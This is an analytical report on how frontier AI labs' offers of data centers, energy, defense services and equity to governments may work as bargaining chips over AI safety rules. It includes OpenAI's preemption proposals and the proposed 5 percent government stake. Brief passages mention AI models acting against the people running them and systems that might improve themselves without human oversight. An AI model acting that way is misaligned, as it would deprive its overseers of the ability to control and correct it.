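# Frontier AI labs' infrastructure offers to governments and their effect on safety policy

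## What frontier labs offer governments, and what safety policy asks of them

Frontier labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They offer governments data centers, power plants, AI systems for defense and research, and recently some of their own shares. The same governments are deciding how tightly to regulate them. Safety policy is the part of that regulation that deals with serious harm from AI models. It consists of public rules such as required testing, audits, incident reports or limits on development. The risks it covers include models that help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and models that act against the wishes of the people running them.

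People who work on AI governance disagree about whether infrastructure offers give the labs influence over safety rules. They also disagree about whether labs would use their allies in government to seek stricter or looser rules.

### Why a lab needs land, power and permits

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Training a model takes a long calculation, and running it takes a smaller one for each task. Both use specialized chips, most of which are in data centers, large buildings full of servers and cooling equipment. A typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to NS Energy, and the largest ones under construction in 2025 will use twenty times that.

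Buying chips is therefore only part of the job. The lab, or whoever builds for it, also needs a site, building and environmental permits, and a grid connection, which means both a physical link to the electricity network and the utility's agreement to supply that much power. Public bodies control nearly all of this, either directly or through the utilities they regulate.

Companies want cheap electricity and tax breaks from governments, but they want speed more. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled the value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center over a twelve-year life in ten countries. In the United States, it would be worth roughly $10 billion. Opening a year late would reduce that value by about $543 million, doubling the price of electricity would reduce it by $441 million, and losing the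 usual state tax incentives would reduce it by $338 million.

Much of the cost of delay is lost sales, since a facility of this size brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Delay also leaves money already committed to the project idle. And a lab that gets its chips sooner can train a better model sooner, which brings in customers and helps it build the next model. The inputs are partly guesswork because companies keep much of the relevant data private, so the ranking is more reliable than any single figure. A 100-megawatt site is also small compared with the newest training clusters, for which a few months' head start is worth billions.

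Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States. They estimate two to three years for most of the other countries in their ten-country comparison, with Germany the slowest. Where grid connections are slow, some American developers are putting gas-fired generators on their own sites. This is expensive because reliable on-site gas power requires building 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center needs, according to the International Energy Agency's April 2026 analysis, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

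### Renting compute and owning it

Frontier labs differ in how much of their compute they own. Google and Meta own enormous data centers, and Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute. xAI has built much of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented theirs from cloud companies, the largest of which are Amazon and Microsoft.

Labs often promise infrastructure that their partners will build. OpenAI's best-known site, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips by December 2025. A developer called Crusoe built it, and the cloud company Oracle operates it. Amazon owns Anthropic's cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana, which appears to hold more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined. When a lab that rents offers a government a data center, it is mainly offering to use the building and pay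 for it over many years. Other companies or investors supply the money, the construction crews and often the land deal.

An infrastructure offer can fail for reasons unrelated to the lab or the government. The IEA notes that data centers now cost too much for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so construction depends on lenders' confidence, and it expects that some announced projects will never be built. Companies that own data centers face the same problem on a smaller scale because they also rent capacity. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

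### The scale of spending and electricity use

That cut comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of capital expenditure, meaning money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. It lists the four largest spenders' own plans for 2026 as they stood in January and in October.

| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
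| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, points out that the total is nearly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put an earlier, lower estimate of $670 billion at about 2 percent of the US economy. These company-wide figures include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. They also leave out spending by everyone else, including Oracle and the smaller developers that labs rent from.

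Electricity use by data centers of all kinds is growing quickly from a fairly low base. It was 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, and in April the IEA projected 950 for 2030, about 3 percent of world demand. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the agency's November *World Energy Outlook* puts the 2030 figure at about 1,000. An older IEA forecast of 945 terawatt-hours was slightly more than Japan's entire consumption, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025).

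Data centers use three percent of the world's electricity, a share that would be easy to miss if they weren't clustered together. They are also built faster than power plants and transmission lines. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their demand grew 17 percent that year, while electricity demand as a whole grew 3 percent. For a governor or mayor, this means a very large new customer on the local grid and constituents who worry about their bills.

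### Four kinds of offer

An infrastructure offer is a lab's promise to build, fund or supply data centers, energy or national-security services that a government wants. Company shares are a fourth kind of offer. They only loosely count as infrastructure, but labs offer them to the same officials and for some of the same reasons.

Data centers are the most familiar offer. When the US Department of Energy asked for ideas on how companies might build AI infrastructure on federal land, OpenAI (2025) responded in May by describing Stargate, its data-center program. The first campus was in Abilene, and the company was looking for more sites in Texas and other states. OpenAI wrote that investment in AI infrastructure would bring tens of thousands of jobs, a modernized grid that includes nuclear power, and a network of chip factories. In the same document, it asked for faster permits, fixed deadlines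 for official reviews, simple leases, competitive electricity tariffs and targeted tax incentives. Outside the United States, the OpenAI for Countries program offers help building local data centers, and partner countries are to invest in Stargate in exchange.

Governments want data centers for jobs, growth and prestige, since a country without one can look left behind. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that countries hosting the compute will have more say over who controls AI and how people use it. The economic case is weaker than it looks from the headline sums. Chips and other computing equipment make up the large majority of a data center's cost, and most of that money goes to manufacturers outside the region. Construction employs many people for a couple of years, but the finished building needs relatively few.

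Energy offers are usually long contracts to buy power, which give plant owners the confidence to build or restart plants. Microsoft, for example, agreed to buy electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Google and Amazon have also signed nuclear deals. Agreements tied to small modular reactors, compact nuclear plants that manufacturers hope to produce in series, rose from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts, according to w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030*. Hardly any such reactors are running yet, so most of that capacity is only planned.

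Governments are attracted by new generating capacity that taxpayers don't have to finance, and by some protection against the criticism that data centers push up household bills. Technology companies responded to the same worry in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of 2026, promising to pay for the power their data centers need. According to the IEA, a large new customer can lower prices on a grid with spare capacity but raise them where supply is tight.

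National-security and government services cover AI models for armed forces, intelligence agencies, public laboratories and ordinary departments. In January 2025 OpenAI began a multi-year partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the New Mexico institution that designed the first atomic bombs and still works on nuclear weapons. Governments want these services to gain military advantage and speed up science, and because they fear a rival will do so first. Asianet Newsable reported that a 2026 White House directive ordered national-security agencies to speed up their use of commercial AI models. A lab that rents all its compute can still make this kind of offer largely on its own, because it is selling the model.

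The newest and least settled idea is to give governments shares in the labs. In July 2026 Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described very preliminary talks, first reported by the *Financial Times*, about giving the US government 5 percent of OpenAI. The company hoped that other labs would give similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had shown no sign of doing so, according to Tom's Hardware. In a partial precedent, the government took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and the shares then rose by nearly 400 percent. That deal rested on an existing law, the CHIPS Act, whereas a stake in the AI labs would probably need a new act of Congress. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, still considered proposals for a public stake far from fruition.

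A government might want shares in AI companies because the companies may become extraordinarily valuable, and voters who fear for their jobs would like some of the proceeds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives much the same reason for offering them. Speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raised less flattering possible motives, such as winning President Trump's friendship or securing government contracts, and one investor told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move". Whatever Altman's motive, a government that owned part of OpenAI would stand to gain or lose money from its own decisions about whether to hold back an OpenAI model.

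### The instruments of safety policy

Safety rules come in many strengths. Running roughly from the weakest to the strongest, the main instruments work like this:

- Voluntary commitments are promises that no law or contract enforces. In 2023 seven companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, promised the White House that they would test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. A company that breaks such a promise risks its reputation and little else.
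- Technical standards describe good practice, for instance how to test a model or secure it against theft. They bind nobody until a law or a contract refers to them.
- Testing agreements give a government body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, early access to a model so that its staff can look for dangerous abilities. The lab usually keeps the final decision on release.
- Contract terms apply when a government buys AI or grants land or power for it. The government can insist on security measures or audits, though only from companies that want the deal.
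- Transparency laws force companies to disclose things. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state.
- Laws on conduct go further and require companies to act. The European Union's AI Act obliges the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and it backs those duties with fines.
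- Licensing and limits on development would make a company get approval before training or releasing a model, or would cap the compute it may use. China comes closest, since companies there must pass a security assessment before opening a chatbot to the public, but the assessment deals largely with political content.

An instrument's legal force is only a rough guide to how much it matters in practice. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, stresses that compliance is voluntary. Yet a month later, Axios reported that the White House had still not decided when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. A request can carry more weight than its wording suggests when the government making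 it also grants permits and contracts. Binding laws can be weaker than they look if the regulator has no staff to enforce them or if federal law overrides a state's law.

Labs take part in the debate over which of these instruments governments should use. A lab's safety position is what it publicly says safety policy should require, together with any limits it places on the use of its own models, such as refusing to let customers use them for certain weapons. Labs don't always favor light regulation. In early June 2026 Anthropic warned that its systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight, and it joined OpenAI in asking Congress for more safeguards. That same week Altman was in Washington to meet lawmakers and administration officials, some of whom had already heard the pitch for a government stake in OpenAI.

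## When an offer is a bargaining chip

Labs often ask a government for favors and promise it investment in the same week, or in the same document. Most of this is ordinary lobbying by companies that need land and power. It becomes a trade only when the investment depends on the favor or the favor depends on the investment.

A bargaining chip is an offer whose delivery a company links, openly or tacitly, to a decision the other side will make. An infrastructure offer counts as one if three things are true:

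1. The government wants what the company is offering.
2. The company can withhold it.
3. The company links delivery to a decision that the government has yet to make.

Officials in the same government want different things, so an offer works as a bargaining chip only if someone with influence over the decision wants it. A governor who wants a data center may have no vote on an AI bill, and the legislators who vote on it may represent districts that would get none of the jobs.

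A lab largely loses the ability to withhold a data center once it has signed leases and its partners have started building, because stopping would waste the money already spent. It may never have had that ability if other companies own and fund the site, as they do at OpenAI's Abilene campus. Even a lab that can withhold a data center has leverage only if refusing would hurt the government more than the lab. Its offer is a weak bargaining chip if another company would readily build on the same site within a month.

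The link between the offer and a government decision is the hardest condition to establish. If the lab would build the data center whatever the government decided, the offer is not a bargaining chip. The price doesn't count as a link, since every seller makes delivery depend on payment. OpenAI for Countries, which trades help with data centers for investment in Stargate, meets all three conditions, but the linked decision is about money. The trades that matter for safety policy are those linked to decisions about testing, audits, liability or other rules for dangerous models. Governments have bargaining chips too, since they can reserve land, permits or contracts for companies that accept their terms.

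### From explicit exchange to ordinary investment

Suppose a lab is planning a $10 billion campus in a state whose legislature is debating a bill to require outside audits of AI models. The campus and the bill could be related in four ways.

- In an explicit exchange, the lab tells the governor that it will build only if the audits come out of the bill. The governor could equally propose the reverse, offering the land only if the lab accepts audits.
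- In a package, the two sides negotiate the campus, a tax break and the audit rule together and announce them together. No clause makes one part depend on another, but both sides expect the whole deal to unravel if either drops a part.
- In a tacit understanding, nobody mentions a link. The governor suspects that the lab will look elsewhere if the bill passes, the lab knows this, and the audit rule quietly dies in committee.
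- In ordinary investment, the lab picks the state because power is cheap there, and it would build whether or not the bill passed.

An explicit exchange usually leaves some record, and a package leaves at least a shared date and shared signatures. A tacit understanding leaves almost no evidence, so from the outside it can look exactly like ordinary investment. People can therefore see a tacit bargain behind every data center or deny that there are any, depending on how much they already trust the labs. Internal messages would help settle the question, as would a pattern such as a lab repeatedly dropping projects in states that passed strict laws while its competitors kept building there.

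Some related practices have their own rules. Bribery law covers payments to officials personally, campaign-finance law covers political donations, and local benefit agreements set out what a developer owes a town.

### Strengthening and dilution

A trade strengthens a safety position if it makes a binding rule more likely or stricter. It dilutes the position if the lab softens what it asks for, or if the government adopts less than it otherwise would have. A binding rule is one that a law or contract enforces, rather than a voluntary commitment. A contract that requires a lab to let officials test its models therefore counts, but only for that lab.

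A trade weakens or strengthens safety policy relative to what would have happened without it, which may differ from what existed before. Suppose a state has no AI law and its legislature is about to require yearly audits. A lab promises to build a campus there, and the legislature instead passes a law that only makes labs publish their safety plans. The state's rules are now stricter than they were a year ago, but weaker than they would have been without the trade. In the opposite case, a lab that had fought the audit bill drops its opposition to get a permit, and the bill passes. The trade strengthened the rules, even though the lab cared only about the permit.

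Nobody can observe what would have happened without the trade, so the evidence has to be indirect. Drafts of a bill from before and after the offer are good evidence, as are the lab's earlier statements on the same point. Comparisons with similar governments that received no offer also help. Timing alone is poor evidence, because legislators weaken bills for many reasons and technology companies frequently announce data centers. Often the most likely conclusion will be that an offer had no effect in either direction.

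A single trade can add some safety duties and remove others. Congress might pass a binding federal testing rule and, in the same act, preempt stricter state laws. Preemption is when federal law or policy overrides state law on the same subject. The fair comparison is then between all the duties a lab has after the trade and all the duties it would have had without it.

### Model access in exchange for preemption

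In March 2025, OpenAI proposed an unusually explicit exchange, though it wasn't offering infrastructure. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked the public for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI's vice president of global affairs replied with 15 pages of proposals, starting with preemption of state AI laws (Lehane, 2025). He described a tradition of the government "receiving learnings and access, where appropriate, in exchange for" giving companies relief. He wanted relief from state AI bills, of which he counted 781 so far that year.

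Under the proposal, labs would work "on a purely voluntary and optional basis" with a single federal office, perhaps a reworked version of the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tested advanced models. Federal officials would learn about the risks and abilities of new models, could test them on secure government premises, and would coordinate technical standards. In return, companies would get classified threat intelligence, an easier route to government contracts, protection for the information they shared, and "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Lehane's example of such a regulation was SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI had opposed the bill, and the governor had vetoed it in 2024.

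The request was narrower than the figure of 781 suggests. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that states were considering measures on everything from deepfakes to bias, while the protection Lehane spelled out covered only rules on frontier model security. But those rules make up nearly all state-level safety policy. Lehane said in an interview that part of the incentive to cooperate should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff", which he expected to be much worse than a federal system.

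All three conditions hold. Federal officials had reason to want an early look at the models, the labs could refuse because no federal law required them to grant it, and Lehane stated the link himself. However, the White House could support the deal but not deliver its side, because preemption would take an act of Congress, as Lehane acknowledged in a footnote.

Lehane put his infrastructure requests in a separate part of the submission. They included government guarantees and purchases of computing capacity, tax credits, loans, a national program to build transmission lines, and special zones with faster permits. He warned that if the United States was slow, investors' money would go to projects "backed and shaped by the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI repeated the warning in milder words to the Department of Energy that May. This is a forecast about global investors, though it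 sounds a little like a threat to withhold investment. OpenAI didn't say in either document that it would take Stargate elsewhere. The bargaining chip in Lehane's proposal was access to models, and he didn't link any data center to preemption.

Asking for preemption is not a trade in itself. In the same consultation, which drew more than 8,700 submissions, Google asked for federal policy to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", TechTarget reported. OpenAI's request differed from this sort of lobbying because Lehane set out what the government would get in return.

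If Congress had accepted the proposal as written, the trade would have weakened safety policy. Participating labs would have escaped binding state rules by joining a voluntary partnership that they could leave. However, a federal office with access to classified intelligence can look for dangers that a state agency would struggle to find, and a lab may show more to an office that cannot fine it. If Lehane had proposed mandatory testing in exchange for preemption, the trade might have strengthened the rules.

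How much the labs stood to gain is less clear. Most state bills never become law, so 781 greatly overstates how many new laws they faced, though California's governor did sign SB 53 six months later. OpenAI's position hardly changed, because it had already opposed state rules of this kind.

### Anthropic's request for faster permits

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028. It expected that training a single leading model would by then take a 5-gigawatt data center, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Construction could take up to two years, so developers would need their permits by 2026. Many approvals take at least that long on average, and new transmission lines have taken more than ten years.

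Anthropic proposed several ways around the delay, most of which the executive branch could carry out without Congress:

- The government would lease land belonging to the Defense and Energy Departments for data centers, so that developers would not need state and local zoning approval.
- Agencies would study the environmental effects of data centers in general before anyone picked a site, then reuse the study for each project.
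- The Energy Department would form partnerships with the builders of some power lines, which would let it approve routes in place of state regulators.
- As a last resort, the government would order utilities to connect projects that were critical to national security.

The government clearly wanted more AI infrastructure, but Anthropic hadn't promised to build a particular campus, so it had nothing specific to withhold. Its summary of its proposals mentioned no exchange. Instead, its lobbying was fairly technical and appealed to the national interest, asking whether America would "offshore" the infrastructure and the jobs that come with it.

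Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted the federal government to bypass the states, which makes the two documents easy to confuse. Anthropic wanted to bypass them on zoning and transmission lines. Granting all its requests would have left every state's AI safety rules unchanged, so the proposals neither strengthened nor weakened safety policy.

A skeptic could reply that a lab that needs permits from an administration will hesitate to criticize that administration's AI policy. The government would then hold the bargaining chip, even without an explicit deal. The paper can't settle whether this happened. In June 2026 Anthropic was still asking Congress for more safeguards, which suggests it had not gone quiet, though it might have asked for even more if it hadn't needed permits.

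### OpenAI's request for a wider tax credit

On October 27, 2025, Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House science office again, asking it to work with Congress to expand the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit. This tax credit for building chip factories would then also cover AI data centers, the production of AI servers, and grid equipment such as transformers. The credit is worth up to 35 percent of eligible spending, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025), so a company with $10 billion of such spending could save up to $3.5 billion.

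In the same letter, Lehane said OpenAI had announced six Stargate sites with nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. It expected to secure the rest of its original $500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment by the end of the year. He also wanted the United States to add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year. It had added 51 in 2024, while China had added 429.

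Lehane did not make the $400 billion promise conditional on the tax relief he requested alongside it. He wrote that the sites were under way and the program was ahead of schedule, which would weaken any threat to cancel. He argued that cheaper construction would mean more construction. Companies in most industries say this about their own taxes, and it is often partly true. Until officials start bargaining over the tax credit, his request is that of a company making an ordinary investment.

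Two other proposals in the letter come closer to the definition. The government was short of AI chips on its classified networks, so Lehane offered a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and the government would set up secure data centers for defense and intelligence work. OpenAI could withhold this, but the offer was tied to the government's decision on whether to take part in the project, so it was closer to a sale than to a trade over safety rules.

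The other was a new version of the March exchange. Companies that worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, would be exempt from certain state laws. Lehane had described these in March as rules on frontier model "security", but now he wrote "security and safety". He was content for states to experiment with policies on child safety, AI literacy and education. SB 53 had become law by October, so the trade would have removed existing duties to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. This makes the case that the offer would dilute safety policy stronger than it was in March.

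Andrew Leahey, a law professor at Drexel University, criticized the tax request in his Bloomberg Government column. He wrote that Stargate's host states already routinely give data centers long property-tax exemptions, cheap land and discounted electricity, and that Congress should not add a federal credit without enforceable conditions. He wanted companies to repay the money if promised jobs never appeared, disclose overlapping state tax deals, and report their energy use. Although he wanted the government to bargain much harder, he didn't suggest asking for safety testing in return. Congress could write that condition into a tax credit as easily as the others.

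That November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the government should "backstop" the company's spending on chips and data centers, that is, promise to cover losses on it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). She later walked the remark back. Under such a guarantee, the government would have lost money whenever a safety rule seriously hurt OpenAI's business. Owning shares in the company raises much the same worry.

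### The proposed 5 percent stake

The *Financial Times*'s July 2026 report on the government stake in OpenAI was fairly limited and relied on two people familiar with the talks. Altman proposed that every leading American AI developer put 5 percent of its stock into a common fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Tom's Hardware calculated that OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion.

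Altman had raised the idea with President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and more recently with Senator Bernie Sanders. The Decoder, citing the same report, said the talks were still "conceptual" after more than a year. Axios, which had its own source, reported no condition attached to the shares and said it was unclear what a stake would accomplish beyond bringing the labs closer to the government.

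Altman had also made part of the case in public. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had outlined a public wealth fund in April and that Altman had been privately pitching a government stake well before Sanders took up the subject in June.

The claims about motive come from other people. Tom's Hardware pointed out in its headline that the news came days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, which could suggest that OpenAI was offering shares to get the model released. The talks had started long before the delay, so the delay doesn't explain why they began, but OpenAI may have pressed harder once it had a model waiting.

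Investors told Axios that the idea looked like a publicity stunt to reassure people who feared for their jobs. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations thought OpenAI needed the money and wanted the government as its "chief salesperson", and cited Lutnick's calls to other technology executives after the government bought a stake in Intel. These are guesses about what Altman wanted, some of them informed.

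Avoiding a larger tax is another possible motive. Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the top AI companies, paid in stock into a public fund. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that people in the industry who liked the idea of a fund had 1 to 5 percent in mind. A voluntary 5 percent is a tenth of what Sanders proposed. If OpenAI was hoping to influence a decision, it may have been one unrelated to safety.

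OpenAI's offer easily meets two of the three conditions. Trump liked the idea of a public stake and told reporters, "It would be a beautiful thing". OpenAI can refuse to hand over its own shares, though it can't deliver the whole fund without its competitors. Axios reported that Anthropic had argued for a similar policy, capital accounts for everyone with priority for people in jobs exposed to AI, but that is not an offer of its own stock. The third condition is a link between the offer and a government decision. Nobody has reported that OpenAI asked for a particular decision in return, so the stake is at most a possible tacit understanding.

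A stake could weaken safety policy even if nobody bargained over it, since the government would share in OpenAI's losses. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that even 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. If holding back a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5 percent stake would lose about $4.3 billion. The Treasury could absorb that loss, which is well under a thousandth of annual federal spending. The pressure would probably be greater if the shares went into household investment accounts, one of the options Axios described, because millions of voters would see the loss directly.

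Altman wrote in the *Financial Times* that citizens and their elected representatives "must make the rules". He also proposed a US-led international forum to set AI standards. Axios suggested that this might let the government invest without regulating so heavily, but that is Axios's inference.

In June, Stan noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) that no legal mechanism existed for a public stake in OpenAI. The latest public accounts of the talks date from July 2026, and there was no public sign of an agreement as of early December.

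## What gives one side leverage over the other

An offer can meet all three conditions for a bargaining chip and still change nothing. Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision because that party would lose more than you would if it refused. How much each party would lose depends on its outside option, which is what it gets without an agreement. A lab's outside option is usually its next-best site, while a government's might be another developer or leaving the site undeveloped.

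### A worked example

Suppose a lab wants to build a campus on public land, and the government is considering a safety rule in the lease that would let inspectors check what the lab trains there. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

The campus is worth 10 to the government in taxes, jobs and prestige. The rule costs the lab 3 and is worth 5 to the public. If the lab goes elsewhere, the land stays empty and the government gets nothing.

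The rule makes the lab 3 worse off. If this site beats the lab's next-best site by 4, the lab accepts the rule because it is still 1 better off here, and the government gets 15. If the site is better by only 2, the lab refuses, because accepting would leave it 1 worse off than it would be elsewhere. The government can then drop the rule and get 10, or keep the rule, pay the lab slightly over 1 through a tax break or cheaper rent, and get nearly 14.

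| What the government does | It gets, if the site is better by 4 | It gets, if the site is better by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insists on the rule | 15 | 0 |
| Drops the rule | 10 | 10 |
| Keeps the rule and pays slightly over 1 | nearly 14 | nearly 14 |

The government can pay the lab to accept the rule because the rule is worth more to the public (5) than it costs the lab (1). The lab may hold out for more than 1, since the government would pay up to 5 rather than drop the rule.

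The government rarely knows how good the lab's next-best site is, and the lab has an incentive to exaggerate. If the government can pay, it doesn't need to find out, because it gets nearly 14 either way. But the officials who write safety rules often have no power to hand out tax breaks. If they can only insist or give in, insisting gets them 15 if the lab stays and nothing if it leaves, while giving in gets them a certain 10. Insisting makes sense only if they are more than two-thirds sure that the lab would stay. A lab with no good alternative can therefore get a rule dropped by keeping officials less sure than that.

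The government's outside option matters as much as the lab's. If a second developer would accept the rule and bring in 8, the government could get 13 without the lab, so it would be worse off dropping the rule for 10.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a data center's owner more than losing the usual state tax incentives, so much of a site's advantage is speed. A state that can connect a campus a year before its rivals could therefore ask for a lot in return. Requiring audits and incident reports would probably offset very little of that advantage, though a limit on training could offset all of it.

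### Site-based and sale-based rules

The inspection rule in the example is site-based, meaning it applies only to what a company does in a particular place. A sale-based rule applies to any company that sells its model in the jurisdiction, wherever it keeps its computers.

Suppose the government replaces the inspections with an outside audit of every model sold in the state, which also costs the lab 3. The lab now pays 3 whether it builds here or across the border. This site is still better by 2, so the lab builds here and the government gets 15 without paying anything.

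To escape the audit, the lab would have to stop selling in the state. That would be absurd in a large market, but the threat to leave is credible in a small country, where sales might earn the lab less than 3.

Farrell and Newman (2016), in *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power*, argue that businesses have power over governments when they can credibly threaten to take their money elsewhere, and that governments can limit that option. European privacy regulators did this by restricting data transfers and extending their rules abroad, so companies that moved overseas still had to follow European standards. The EU's AI Act similarly covers general-purpose models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based. Companies can also make it easier to leave. In Farrell and Newman's example, businesses used their influence over an international accounting standards body to narrow the differences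 between European and American rules.

A lab can still threaten to build elsewhere under a sale-based rule. It might move its campus as a punishment, accepting the loss of 2 to discourage other governments that are considering audits. If the two sites are almost equally good, the lab loses almost nothing by moving.

Limits on training can depend on where a model is trained or where it is sold. A lab can avoid a state's cap on training compute by training elsewhere, unless the state bans the sale of models trained above the cap. Governments can also grant land, permits, power or contracts only to companies that accept stated terms. This practice, called conditionality, usually produces rules tied to a site. Officials can often impose such terms without a new law, but a lab with another good site can avoid them.

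### After the campus is built

Before construction, the lab in the example gives up only 2 a year by going elsewhere. Afterwards, it has a building it can't move and a grid connection it may have waited years for. Suppose abandoning these would cost it another 20 a year. Staying is then worth 22 a year more than leaving, so the government could impose the inspections, and several other rules, without losing the campus.

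Leverage can shift from a company to a government once the company has invested. Raymond Vernon described this reversal in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and scholars call it the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how it works. A company that could invest in several countries gets generous terms from one of them. Once it has sunk its money there, the government can raise taxes, add conditions or even seize the assets, as some governments did to foreign oil and mining companies in the 1970s.

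A lab that expects this won't build without some protection, and if it doesn't build, the government loses its 10. So both sides can gain from a promise that the government can't easily break, such as a long contract.

Ohio promised Amazon, Meta and Google, in agreements signed between 2014 and 2018, that their data-center equipment anywhere in the state would be exempt from sales tax for up to 40 years if they met investment targets, according to *Ohio's biggest data centers secured decades of tax breaks* (2026). The exemptions last until at least 2055, 2056 and 2058, according to contract documents described in WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the state's data-center exemption cost nearly $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, compared with the $136 million the state had expected.

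Vernon's theory predicts that a government in this position will demand better terms, and Ohio's legislators tried to get them. They voted to end the exemption for new agreements, but the governor vetoed the change. When the House speaker began counting votes for an override, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta signed a letter warning that an override could make projects much harder to finance (WYSU, 2026). In June 2026 the legislature considered halving the exemption for new projects while leaving existing contracts alone, but the two chambers couldn't agree on the bill (Trau, 2026, *Lawmakers fail to reach data center deal*).

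The state's development director suggested trying to renegotiate the old contracts, but conceded that the companies would decide based on "the best movement forward for their business". Stein (2026), in *Legislature could rein in data centers' sales-tax break*, proposed getting around the contracts by taxing the equipment itself. A Senate bill to end new exemptions had its first hearing in November, but was unlikely to pass, according to Focal News' *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax Break* (2026).

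A contract can fix a tax rate much more securely than it can rule out a safety law. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the US Supreme Court held that a legislature cannot bargain away its power to protect public health and morals. A state's promise never to regulate AI models would probably fail for a similar reason. A contract with Ohio also wouldn't protect a lab from a law passed in California.

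Federal preemption would override every state's safety rules at once, including rules on sales within a state, which a lab can't escape by moving. A lab that plans to spend billions on data center campuses has good reason to seek preemption before construction, while it can still threaten to build less.

It is unclear how far Vernon's theory, the obsolescing bargain, applies to data centers. Eden and colleagues report that in most case studies companies kept their bargaining power and the original terms held. Stephen Kobrin's 1987 study, *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Kobrin saw strong evidence for the obsolescing bargain in mining and oil, but not in manufacturing. Factories are smaller and easier to move than mines, and their technology is harder to copy. A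 company that keeps bringing new technology also gives the government a reason to treat it well.

Nobody can move a data center's building or grid connection, but chips account for most of the cost, and the owner must replace them every few years to stay competitive. Each replacement is a new decision about whether to invest. Renting also shifts risk from the tenant to the owner. If Texas imposed a costly rule on the Abilene campus, OpenAI could in principle leave when its contract ended, while the companies that own and operate the campus would still have a site subject to the rule.

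### When the government depends on the lab

The company can also gain power after the deal. Eden and colleagues describe a study of foreign carmakers in Mexico, where the government was strongest at the start, when the companies wanted access to Mexican buyers. The carmakers' position later improved as they built close ties with local suppliers and customers, and as the government wanted the new technology they kept promising.

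Dependence is a government's reliance on a supplier it could replace only slowly or at high cost. Suppose an agency gets a benefit of 10 a year from a lab's model and would get 9 from a competitor's, so it would lose 1 if the lab left. A few years later, its staff have built software and procedures around the model, and switching would cost another 6, bringing the total loss to 7. If the lab then threatens to quit over a contract term that requires safety testing and is worth 5 to the public, the agency does better to give in, whereas at the start it would have kept the term and let the lab go.

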